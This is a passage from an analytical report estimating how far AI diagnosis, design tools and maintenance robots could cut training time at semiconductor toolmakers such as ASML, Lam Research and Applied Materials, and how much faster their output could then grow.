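If a new hire spends 40 of their 190 days learning to diagnose faults, as assumed in the previous estimates, L is $16,000 in wages at $400 a day. If F were $2 million, for illustration, the company would need 125 learners on that tool to break even. Applied Materials had 625 active certifications in fiscal 2019, so a thousand recruits spread evenly would average fewer than two per certification. Copying would break even first on tools that many people service, unless a general model can learn each new tool cheaply from its manuals. Faster repairs could easily be worth more than the saving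 in training, and counting them would lower the number of learners needed.

Manual skill costs more to copy, because every copy needs a robot.

### What the first copy has to learn from

Toolmakers already have manuals, drawings, fault logs and service records. Applied Materials' software monitors more than 37,000 chambers, the compartments where tools process wafers, and diagnoses faults in them, according to the company's *Q3 Fiscal 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). The system that scores its engineers also sorts repairs by symptom and by the part of the tool that failed, Training magazine reported. If those records include what finally fixed each fault, they are close to ideal for training a diagnostic model.

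Other useful data are spread across different companies. The toolmaker may know how a tool was running, but the chipmaker knows whether the wafers were any good and has strong reasons to keep its recipes secret. Suppliers often know most about the modules they make. Some of the historical data are also missing. *DML–LLM Hybrid Architecture for Fault Detection and Diagnosis in Sensor-Rich Industrial Systems* reports that a batch of 25 wafers in an advanced fab can go through 1,000 to 2,000 steps and generate 300 to 800 gigabytes of data. Fabs used to keep only samples or summaries, so the archive used to train a model may lack the reading that would have explained a fault.

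Some know-how was never written down, which is partly why ASML's engineers for New Taipei have to learn from the people who already build the modules. A toolmaker could record such experts at work. One KLA tool can have 300 units that engineers replace in the field. Recording an expert replacing each unit three times, at four hours a time, would take 3,600 hours, or about five months on one training machine running day and night. Doing this for all 200 of KLA's product types would take about 82 years of machine time. KLA could finish in seven months by using all 140 of its training machines, but nobody could train on them during that time.

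That is probably an overestimate, since many tools must be simpler and share parts. It would be needed only once, except for new products. But video shows the order of the steps much better than it shows how hard the expert pushed. A robot would need force measurements or a lot of practice to learn that, and would presumably break some parts while learning.

### Software and mechanical design

Software is the design work AI can take over most easily, because a model can write code, run it and correct it without waiting for anyone to build a part. ASML made its largest public commitment to AI in September 2025, when it announced that it would invest €1.3 billion in the French AI company Mistral, for a share of about 11%, and use AI in its products, research and operations. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, said in the company's interview on its third-quarter results that Mistral's strength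 in coding was one reason ASML chose it. He said the speed and precision of ASML's machines increasingly depend on software, although people tend to think of the machines as hardware.

The first uses were fairly modest. Mistral AI's *ASML and Mistral* (2026) lists agents that check software for reliability problems, analysis of machine logs to find the causes of faults, and automatic technical documentation. The documentation may matter more than it sounds, because a model given every subsystem's documents might provide the overview that ASML's architects lack and be good at tracing how a change in one subsystem would affect the others. This would work only if the documents were correct.

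In mechanical design, ASML's AI helps engineers compare alternatives, taking account of cost and ease of manufacture. ASML reported that the software had explored more than 12,000 designs by June 2026. That shows the software is in use, but not whether the designs were good. The number of prototypes avoided or months saved would be much better evidence. Applied Materials said in its August 2026 call that AI was significantly speeding up product development, but it didn't give a figure for the time saved either.

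Lam's chief executive, Tim Archer, said in January that the company uses digital twins, which are detailed simulations of its tools and processes, to shorten development (MarketBeat's *Lam Research Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026)). A good enough simulation would give a mechanical designer the quick feedback that a programmer already has. But someone still has to build the part to check the simulation, so AI will probably replace fewer mechanical designers than programmers.

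### Process development

In the 2023 Lam Research study that compared junior and senior process engineers, Kanarik and colleagues also had computer algorithms play the same game. They wanted to know whether an algorithm could find a working recipe for a simulated etch process for less than the $105,000 the best engineer had spent.

The researchers chose three versions of Bayesian optimisation, a method that uses the results so far to choose the next experiment. None of the algorithms had any built-in information about etching. Each started with 32 random recipes, then tested one recipe at a time, and the researchers repeated this 100 times per algorithm. They stopped any attempt whose cost reached $105,000, except one that they let continue out of interest. It met the target at $739,000.

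The researchers then had the engineer start the search and, at some point, give the algorithm the results so far and a narrower range of settings to search. From then on, the algorithm chose every recipe.

| Player | Result |
|---|---|
| Best engineer alone | $105,000 |
| Algorithms alone | 13 of 300 attempts beat the engineer |
| Engineer first, handing over early | 20–43% of attempts beat the engineer, depending on the algorithm |
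| Engineer first, handing over at the best point to the best algorithm | Median of $52,000 |

Knowledge of physics is most valuable at the start, when almost every recipe fails. By narrowing the range of settings, the engineer made a random recipe 90 times as likely to meet the target, though the chance was still only 0.27%. The engineers changed only one or two settings at a time in 95% of their recipes, so that they could understand the results. This habit held them back near the target, where they struggled to get every measurement right at once. The algorithms changed many settings together. If the engineer handed over to the algorithm too early, it had too little information, and if she handed over too late, she had already spent too much on experiments that barely helped it.

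The $52,000 somewhat understates what the combination would cost in practice, because the researchers found the best handover point by trying several, and an engineer with a real process would have to guess it. But the rules also put the algorithms at a disadvantage. The algorithms ran one recipe at a time, at $2,000 each, while the engineers usually ran batches of four, at $1,250 per recipe. The algorithms also didn't use the pictures of the etched hole, which the engineers could see.

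The result is now best treated as dated, at least for the first half of the game. Today's language models are trained on a great deal of plasma physics and can interpret images, so they may be able to do the early search that the 2023 algorithms could not. Kanarik and colleagues expected that algorithms with built-in knowledge could take over sooner. Lam already has the simulator and the human scores for comparison, but it doesn't seem to have published a rerun with a current model in the engineer's place.

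Lam was building the study's lessons into its development work soon after the study came out, according to *AI for IC process technology development* (2023). Lam Research's *How Virtual Twins and Machine Learning Optimize DRAM Yield* describes how the company has since combined simulation with machine learning to find the causes of faulty memory chips with fewer experiments on real wafers.

NUS CDE (2026) announced that Applied Materials and the National University of Singapore agreed in June 2026 to use AI to speed up process development at their joint laboratory. They plan to train it on data from the laboratory's own equipment, according to CRN Asia's *Applied Materials strengthens manufacturing capacity with new facility in Singapore*. This avoids relying on data that chipmakers keep secret, but the laboratory has to pay for its experiments. A real wafer test costs more than $1,000, so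 a million dollars buys fewer than a thousand results, which is very little data for training a model from scratch.

Field process engineers may lose routine work to AI before their colleagues in development do. When they match a new tool to one that already works, they start close to the target, where Kanarik and colleagues expect algorithms to have the advantage. But matching tools is presumably also how many beginners get to know a process, so a company that automated it would need another way to produce experienced engineers who can develop a process from scratch.

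### Diagnosis and remote support

Second-line engineers who advise colleagues remotely do almost no manual work, so AI could replace more of their job than of any other in field service. The best public evidence is ASML's pilot with Mistral, which identified certain faults over 70% faster. If AI can do that for most faults, first-line engineers will need to escalate far fewer of them.

Faster diagnosis shortens only part of a repair. Suppose a tool is down for ten hours, and engineers spend four of them finding the fault. If AI cuts those four hours by 70%, the tool is back after 7.2 hours, and the other six hours make up 83% of the downtime instead of 60%. As AI gets better at diagnosis, hands-on work, spare parts and tests account for more of the remaining delay.

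Applied Materials added more than 1,000 service engineers in the quarter it reported in August, over a tenth of the roughly 9,000 it had in fiscal 2024, so it isn't acting as if AI will soon replace them. On the same call, the company said AI was helping revenue grow much faster than headcount. With demand rising this fast, Applied can hire many engineers and still grow revenue faster than headcount. It may also be hiring people now for work it expects AI to do later.

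Applied's earlier expectations were also modest. Chris Allan, who runs business operations for its services, told Training magazine that AI and related systems could bring gains worth tens of millions of dollars a year. Gains of $30 million would be about $3,300 per engineer, or eight days' pay at the $400 a day assumed earlier. His estimate dates from around fiscal 2024 and is probably too low now, because AI models have improved a lot since. The company's long-term aim is "semi-autonomous" maintenance, in which people would still do part of the work.

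### Assembly and alignment

AI can take over more of a test technician's job than an assembler's. Test technicians do much of their work on a laptop, and software can already do some of it. ASML uses AI to calibrate the light source of its EUV machines, which reduces manual trial and error and gets the source running sooner. In early tests at one customer, the AI calibration also increased the power of the light reaching the wafer. ASML doesn't say how many hours of an engineer's time this saves.

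Fitting the parts together would be harder to automate, partly because toolmakers build so few machines. ASML plans to produce about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, so a robot that learned to install one particular part would do so about 65 times that year, or a few hundred times if each machine had several such parts. The company could hardly recover the cost of teaching the robot unless it learned from very few demonstrations. Etch and deposition chambers are more promising, because Lam and Applied Materials make far more of them and many are alike.

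Applied could also use its factories' list of critical skills, which they now use for training sign-offs, to decide which tasks to automate first. It could start with robots for the skills that appear in hundreds of instructions and leave those that appear in only a few to people.

### Hands-on maintenance and repair

Lam's Dextro, introduced in December 2024, is the clearest example of a robot doing a service engineer's physical work. A technician wheels it up to the tool on a cart, docks it and operates it remotely. According to Oitzman (2024), in *Lam Research’s Dextro cobot boosts semiconductor production efficiency*, it could do three jobs on certain etch tools:

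- It installs parts that wear out and presses them into place, more than twice as accurately as a person.
- It tightens the bolts that seal the vacuum chamber. People doing this by hand make errors up to 5% of the time.
- It cleans polymer off the chamber walls without anyone having to take apart the lower chamber. A person doing this needs heavy breathing equipment.

Russell Dover, who manages Lam's customer support business, told Oitzman that the robot takes up to 30 minutes per job, including docking, and that the same job typically takes two to four times as long by hand. One robot can handle up to 100 chambers if each needs the job once a month. Those 100 jobs would take the robot at most 50 hours, compared with 100 to 200 hours by hand. Even if a technician stays with the robot throughout, it would save 50 to 150 hours of labor a month, or between a third and almost all of one person's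 working time. Since the robot would otherwise be idle for most of the month, further tasks could add similar savings.

Lam has more than 100,000 chambers in use. If every chamber needed such a job each month and Dextro could do it, about 1,000 robots would save the work of 300 to 900 people. That would be a big help, but Lam has 24,300 employees, and chipmakers employ many of the technicians whose time would be saved. The estimate relies on Lam's own figures for how long the work takes, so the true saving may be smaller.

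The range of work that Lam's robots can do is small but growing quickly. Dextro worked on six types of Lam tool at the end of 2025 and eight by March 2026, when Lam was about to ship the first one for a deposition tool, according to JBizNews' *Lam Research Q3 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). By July, Lam could automate twice as many maintenance tasks as at the start of the year, Archer said in StatementDog's *科林研發 (LRCX) 2026 Q4 法說會逐字稿* (2026). He said the rollout was still in its "very early stages". Lam hasn't said how many robots its customers use. Applied Materials also has robots, and treats working with them as a skill that its engineers at every level need.

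Dextro suits these tasks because they are frequent and nearly identical each time. If each of Lam's chambers needed a task once a month, robots would do it 1.2 million times a year, so Lam could spend a lot on getting it right. A rare repair would not justify that spending, and it may also begin with a broken or stuck part that is out of its usual position. The first version's arm can lift only 5 kilograms and reach 85 centimetres, which rules out many heavier parts. A stronger arm would solve that, but the robot would still need a way to deal with problems such as a stripped thread.

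### A novice directed by an AI expert

Most faults will probably still need a person to repair them for some years after AI can diagnose them. A company could then send a new employee to do the repair, with AI guiding her in place of a senior colleague. Suppose a chamber stops holding its vacuum. The AI compares the pressure log with earlier cases and identifies a seal as the likely cause. It gives her steps for shutting off the gas and power, removing the right cover and finding the seal. She sends the AI a picture of the scratched seal, fits a new one and tightens the bolts in the right order. The AI then runs a leak test and compares the result with the tool's normal readings.

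She doesn't need to know why the seal was the most likely cause, but she must be able to work safely around high voltage and toxic gas, and to fit the seal without contaminating the chamber or scratching it again. She also has to describe accurately what she sees, including anything the camera misses, such as a bolt that turns too easily. And she must be willing to stop when an instruction looks wrong. This is hard for a beginner, because the AI will be right nearly every time and she may have no way to tell when it is wrong.

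KLA's human experts already guide engineers remotely in much this way. Replacing them with AI would remove the limit on how many engineers can get help at once. The evidence on beginners is less encouraging, since mid-2025 chatbots did not make the novices in Hong and colleagues' study more likely to complete the core laboratory tasks.

A company that planned for AI to direct the work could certify people on physical operations that recur on many tools, such as sealing a chamber, connecting a gas line or handling a delicate mirror, instead of on one type of tool at a time. The AI would supply the details of each tool. The overlap between repairs in Muijters' plan for High-NA training suggests that this might work. An engineer trained this way could move from one tool to another without restarting their training.

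Human experts would still handle the repairs that AI couldn't direct. If AI could direct nine repairs out of ten, the remaining tenth would be the hardest. If those repairs now take a third of the experts' time, the same experts could support three times as many novices, rather than ten times as many. That would still be a very large gain for a company short of mentors.

### How much of the shortage could AI remove?

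The optimistic argument is that toolmakers can find people with manual skills fairly easily, but lack people with experience. They already recruit mechanics from the armed forces and vocational schools, who can do the manual work properly on their first day but then spend months or years learning what work a machine needs. On this view, AI can learn that once for everybody, so it could remove most of the expertise shortage even if robots never got much better.

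The opposing argument is that experience and manual skill are hard to separate. An expert may find a fault because a valve feels stiff, which neither the log nor the manual records. Arnaud Hubaux, who runs ASML's AI strategy, said AI is there to "augment our engineers, not replace them". An employer has good reason to say this whatever it expects to happen, just as a company that sells maintenance robots has reason to talk about autonomous fabs. Kanarik and colleagues wrote in 2023 that human expertise would remain essential for the foreseeable future, but they were evaluating algorithms without knowledge of physics.

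The optimists are probably right about common tools, because thousands are in use, records are plentiful and most faults have happened many times before. The sceptics have a stronger case on EUV, where there are fewer machines to learn from, new models keep arriving, and a wrong instruction could damage a machine that costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

The table gives guesses at how much of each job's current working time AI and robots could take over by about 2029 if toolmakers adopt them readily.

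| Job | Share of working time | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Software design | 60–90% | Moderate |
| Mechanical design | 20–50% | Low |
| Process development | 30–70% | Low |
| Diagnosis and remote support | 50–80% | Moderate on common tools, low on EUV |
| Testing and calibration | 30–60% | Low |
| Assembly | 0–10% | Moderate |
| Hands-on maintenance and repair | 5–20% | Low to moderate |

The estimate for hands-on repair could rise quickly if general-purpose robots learned new tasks from a few demonstrations, because preparing them for each task would cost less. The estimate for diagnosis is easier to check now. A toolmaker could stage 50 faults on a training machine and randomly assign half to certified engineers and half to AI-directed novices to repair. The results would show how many months of the engineers' learning the novices could skip.

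## How fast could toolmaking capacity grow if training time fell?

If trained staff were the only limit, halving an 18-month training time would let a toolmaker's output grow by about 29% a year instead of 15%. The gain for ASML over the next two years would probably be much smaller, because it already plans to make about 30% more EUV machines a year and its buildings don't seem to have room for much faster growth before 2029.

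### Four limits on growth

A toolmaker needs people to build its machines, floor space to build them in, parts from suppliers, and installation at fabs that are ready for them. The slowest of these sets the growth rate:

G = min(g + p, f, s, i)

Here g is the growth rate of trained staff, p of output per person, f of the output the floor space allows, s of parts supply and i of installation. The rates are continuous, so g and p can be added.

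ASML's planned growth of 30% a year is the baseline, not a measured maximum. In July an analyst asked whether 85 EUV machines was the most ASML could make in 2027. Dassen said the figure balanced what customers were asking for against what ASML had asked of itself and its suppliers, according to Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026).

Floor space sets a rough upper limit on growth until 2029. If ASML adds a dozen machines to the 110 it is considering for 2028, it will go from 65 to 122 in two years with its existing buildings, or grow 37% a year.

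For staff, the estimates use the earlier growth formula, with one learner for every five competent employees (c = 0.2) and a tenth of staff leaving each year. They also include a guess that the work needed per machine falls by 10% a year.

| Case | Possible staff growth (continuous rate) | Yearly output growth if only staff limited it | Plausible yearly output growth | Next limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
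| Training stays at 18 months | 3% | 15% | 15–30% | Trained staff, mainly for EUV |
| Training takes 9 months | 15% | 29% | 29–37% | Floor space until 2029 |
| AI does design and diagnosis, people do the manual work | 27–59% | 46–100% | 30–45% | Floor space, then suppliers |
| Robots also do much of the manual work | 27–59% | 50–150% | 40–80%, in the 2030s | New buildings, suppliers and customers' fabs |

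### Training unchanged or halved

ASML could still meet its target despite the 15% in the first row. The calculation assumes that every employee takes as long to train as an EUV service engineer, but assemblers probably learn much faster. About 4% of ASML's staff leave each year, fewer than the calculation assumes, and correcting that alone would raise the result to 21%. The people ASML hired in 2022 can also mentor more learners than usual for a while.

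According to the formula, ASML without such help would have to cut the work per machine by 21% a year to grow output by 30% a year while its staff grew by 3%. If training took nine months, a cut of about 10% a year would be enough. A factory can probably cut work by 10% a year for a few years, but 21% a year means halving the work per machine in about three years.

After that, ASML would run out of places to assemble machines. Its new Eindhoven campus will open in 2029 at the earliest, and shorter training would not bring that date forward. An assembler who needed 18 months of training could start in mid-2027 and be ready for the opening, so halving the training time would only let ASML hire that person nine months later.

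Suppliers may take even longer. James (2026) reported in *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* that Zeiss, which makes ASML's optics, opened its first new building in Oberkochen four years after breaking ground there. According to James, ASML stated in its 2025 annual report that Zeiss's capacity limited ASML's output. By October 2026, Fouquet was saying it did not, so the new building may have helped.

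### AI does the diagnosis and people do the manual work

In this case, a new employee learns to work safely and handle parts, and AI supplies most of the knowledge about the machine. The estimate assumes this training takes six months. It also assumes each competent employee can support 0.2 to 0.4 learners, because AI answers most of the questions learners now ask their mentors. The upper figure may be too low, given the earlier estimate that experts could support three times as many novices.

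Field service would get a large one-off gain as well. In the earlier example of a ten-hour repair, AI cut the total to 7.2 hours by finding the fault faster. If engineers' working time fell in the same proportion, each could handle 39% more repairs. ASML's EUV installed base is probably growing by about 22% a year, so this would cover about 20 months of growth before the company needed more engineers.

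Staff would no longer limit output in this case, even at the low end. But output could grow faster than 37% a year before 2029 only if AI also increased the number of machines the existing cabins could produce. Calibration, which AI has already begun to speed up, is the most promising target. If AI cut the time each machine spends in a cabin by a further 10%, the same cabins could produce about 135 machines in 2028 instead of 122, which would raise growth to 44% a year.

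Design work would add little to the number of machines in those two years. Faster design leads to better models later, and designers whose work AI had taken over would need training before they could do assemblers' work.

From 2029, ASML would have more space, so its growth would depend more on its suppliers. If ASML adopted AI and a supplier of an essential module did not, the supplier might still grow by only 15% a year, and ASML could grow no faster once it had used up its stock of that module. If ASML had 20 suppliers it couldn't replace, each with an independent 95% chance of expanding on time, the chance that all 20 would do so would be only 36%. The table's upper figure of 45% assumes that the important suppliers also use AI and benefit from it about as much as ASML would at the low end of its range.

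Chipmakers may also not want to expand that fast. Elon Musk, who is planning his own chip plant, complained that Samsung, TSMC and Micron are only comfortable expanding much more slowly than he would like (van Gerven, 2026, *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing*).

### Robots do much of the manual work

Robots are unlikely to do much of the manual work by 2029, so this case applies to the 2030s. Suppose that over five years they take over half to four-fifths of all the work people still do. Output per person would then be two to five times as high, and a toolmaker could grow by 15 to 38% a year without adding staff. If it also hired as fast as in the previous case, it would have enough staff to grow by roughly 50 to 150% a year.

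The supply of robots is unlikely to be a problem. The research group Epoch AI estimates that factories could plausibly make 5 to 15 million humanoid robots a year by 2030 if demand surged, according to the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, a 2026 series on how fast an automated economy could expand. Supplying one robot for each of ASML's 44,000 employees would take less than 1% of a year's production. It would be much harder to get robots to do delicate work on a machine that ASML builds only a hundred times a year.

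Actual output growth would depend on whether robots also worked for suppliers and on building sites. If they didn't, toolmakers would have the staff to grow but would still wait years for each cleanroom. The table's low end of 40% allows for this delay. Its high end of 80% is the growth rate that *The AI Industrial Explosion* calculates for a whole economy run by robots.

### Shorter training helps most when demand is a surprise

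Extra recruits add little until they finish training, so a company benefits a lot from knowing early that it needs them. Two hypothetical companies each have 1,000 competent employees, lose a tenth of their staff each year, and start filling 200 training places on the same day. One trains people in 18 months and the other in nine, and both start a new group as soon as the previous one finishes.

| Months after the first group starts | Competent staff, 18-month training | Competent staff, 9-month training |
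|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 8 | 936 | 936 |
| 18 | 1,061 | 1,272 |
| 36 | 1,125 | 1,618 |

For the first nine months, the two companies are equally short of people. The one that trains people faster has 20% more competent staff than the other after a year and a half, and 44% more after three years.

Suppose that demand for ASML's EUV machines jumps by 30% overnight, that staff are the only limit, and that ASML can hire and start training everyone it needs on the first day. It would fall 29 machines behind demand before the recruits were ready if training took 18 months, and 15 behind if it took nine. KSL gives a price of roughly $200 million per machine, so the faster training would bring forward about $3 billion of sales.

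If ASML had known about the same increase 18 months ahead, it could have hired early and delivered every machine on time, with or without faster training. Halving training time would then save at most nine months of wages per learner. For 1,000 learners at $400 a day, that is about $80 million, and less if they do useful work while they learn.

The pandemic was one such surprise. Van Gerven recalls that ASML could meet only about half of demand at the peak of the boom. The company responded by planning extra capacity that it could activate when needed. A cleanroom can sit empty for years, but trained people are harder to keep in reserve because they need work to stay in practice and may leave without it.

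Shorter training would reduce the risk of hiring too many people, which exists to some degree even in a planned expansion. According to SemiAnalysis' *ASML & The Semiconductor Market In 2025 & 2030*, ASML wanted in 2022 to be able to make 90 EUV machines a year by 2025. SemiAnalysis doubted that there would be enough demand, and ASML sold about 48 in 2025. A manager who had trained enough people to make 90 would have had almost twice as many as the factory needed. With shorter training, the manager could have waited nine months longer before deciding how many to hire.

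### More wafers from each machine

ASML can increase chipmakers' wafer capacity without making more machines, by making each machine faster. In 2027, it should make 85 EUV machines, a 30% increase, but add about 45% more wafer capacity because the new machines are faster. Without that speed increase, it would have to make 94 machines to add the same capacity.

This makes slow training less damaging. If a staff shortage limited growth in machines to 15%, wafer capacity would still grow by about 28%.

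EUV machines may keep getting faster for some years. ASML has raised the power of its EUV light source from 600 to 1,000 watts in research, which should let a machine process about 330 wafers an hour by 2030 instead of 220, according to KitGuru's *ASML machines could yield 50% more chips by 2030*. That is 11% a year over four years. At the higher speed, 110 machines would process as many wafers as 165 do today.

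Upgrades to machines already in use can add capacity sooner. If customers have about 300 EUV machines, as guessed earlier, making each one 10% faster would add as much capacity as 30 more machines, or nearly half of ASML's output in 2026. Installing the upgrades should take far less work than building and installing 30 machines.

Faster lithography helps only if the rest of the fab keeps up. A fab that prints 45% more wafers also needs more etching, deposition and inspection, so some of the pressure to increase output moves to Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA. Breakdowns also become more expensive, because stopping the faster machine for an hour would lose 330 wafers instead of 220, which would make good service engineers even more valuable.

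### What published models assume about skilled labour

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving, has the most detailed model of how fast physical industry could grow with advanced AI, in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026). He argues that production grows slowly today because factories can make more machines but not more workers. If AI and robots could do all the work, factories could make their own workforce too. Using US data on what each industry buys from the others, he finds that such an economy could double its output about once a year without any other new technology.

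The first part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models an economy in which robots and computers replace every worker, so nobody has to be trained. The model includes delays for equipment and buildings, but they slow growth less than one might expect. With average delays of one month for equipment and six months for structures, and higher costs for mining and energy, the economy grows 80% a year (a continuous rate of 0.59), doubling every 1.2 years.

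The model counts about half of construction time as delay, because builders use materials gradually, so Zeiss's four years of construction would mean a delay of about two years. If every structure in the economy had that delay and equipment took half a year, the growth rate would still be 0.46 per year before the extra costs for mining and energy, and output would double in a year and a half. Slow construction therefore doesn't rule out very fast growth in the long run, although it can hold up one company for years.

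Binder expects growth to start more slowly, because today's economy makes too few machines and too many consumer goods to grow rapidly. In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, energy output takes about four years to double for the first time, while machinery output doubles within months. The machinery result may not hold for toolmakers, because this version of the model divides the economy into only 71 sectors and treats machinery as one of them. It can't show whether a supplier of EUV mirrors would grow as fast as a factory that makes excavators.

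*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) also expects robots to start an industrial explosion, once they are integrated deeply enough into production to sustain their own growth. It expects high demand for humanoid robots at first, because most equipment is designed for human workers. Until there are enough capable robots, companies would still have to train people, but the paper's account of the explosion doesn't depend on how long that training takes.

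*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) models an economy in which machines learn from data generated by production. Data or capital alone leads to only limited growth, but together they can make output grow without bound in a finite time, because more production yields more data, which allows more automation. Something similar could happen on a small scale at a toolmaker, where having more machines in use would produce more repair records to improve the diagnostic AI. But the paper cites earlier work in which growth driven by capital usually requires that capital can readily replace labour. Whether it can is still uncertain for work such as installing a mirror.

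The economic model in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) assumes that some physical tasks are bottlenecks, meaning that output can't keep growing unless people or machines do more and more of the task, or each extra unit of it becomes ever more valuable. It also assumes that the supply of each human skill is fixed. Human labour then remains necessary if at least one essential task is impossible to automate, or if automating it needs more computing power than is available. This conclusion depends heavily on the assumption that such tasks exist. Because the supply of skills is fixed, the model also leaves out training, which is how a toolmaker would get more of a scarce skill.

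*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which is mainly about AI research, draws the same lesson from earlier work on economic growth. If a few essential tasks lag, rapid progress in the others can't sustain growth, and people become the limiting factor.

Binder replies that if people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could do it, so production could grow 20-fold before it needed more workers. His count of people is right, but they would have to learn the remaining task first. If learning it took 18 months and five skilled people could train only one learner at a time, the number of people with that skill would grow by 3% a year, and a 20-fold increase would take about 100 years. With nine months of training, it would take 20 years. If every skilled person trained one learner at a time, it would take about eight years even with 18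 months of training.

Companies would probably do better than this, since people who had worked on the same machines would learn faster and AI could help teach them. Binder also expects that someone would have automated the remaining tasks by then. Still, training time matters most in his argument just before full automation, when a small amount of human work limits a very large amount of machine work.

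Another criticism is that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but give very little evidence of how likely it is. It comes from the person who reposted Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder, on the Effective Altruism Forum. The criticism seems fair, because Binder starts from AI that can do all the cognitive work people do, and he writes that current systems are not close to it. He also treats a few years of slow adoption as unimportant next to the uncertainty about when such AI will arrive. But a delay of a few years matters a great deal to a toolmaker deciding how many people to hire for 2028.

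### Which assumption matters most?

The table's base case is nine months of training, which gives 29% growth if staff are the only limit. The table then changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Range | Yearly output growth if only staff limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Learners per competent employee | 0.1 to 0.4 | 15% to 60% |
| Training time | 18 to 6 months | 15% to 46% |
| Yearly fall in work per machine | 0 to 20% | 16% to 45% |
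| Share of staff leaving each year | 18% to 4.1% | 20% to 36% |

Growth also depends heavily on how many learners each competent employee can support. Doubling that number from 0.2 to 0.4, with training still taking 18 months, would allow output to grow by 28% a year, almost as much as halving the training time would. A toolmaker could therefore gain almost as much from an AI that answered routine questions in place of mentors as from one that taught beginners twice as fast.

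These results apply only while staffing is what limits growth. ASML's present buildings limit growth to about 37% a year until 2029, unless machines spend even less time in the cabins than ASML plans. Epoch AI's podcast discussion *Economics of AI* points out that removing one bottleneck can quickly expose another, but can also allow more growth than anyone expected. For ASML, the first outcome is more likely in the next two years because the next limit, building space, is already known.

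For the 2030s, the most important assumption is how much work robots leave for people. If people still do half of today's work on each machine, a company can double its output without more trained staff. If they do a twentieth, it can increase output 20-fold, provided it can train its current staff to do the remaining work.
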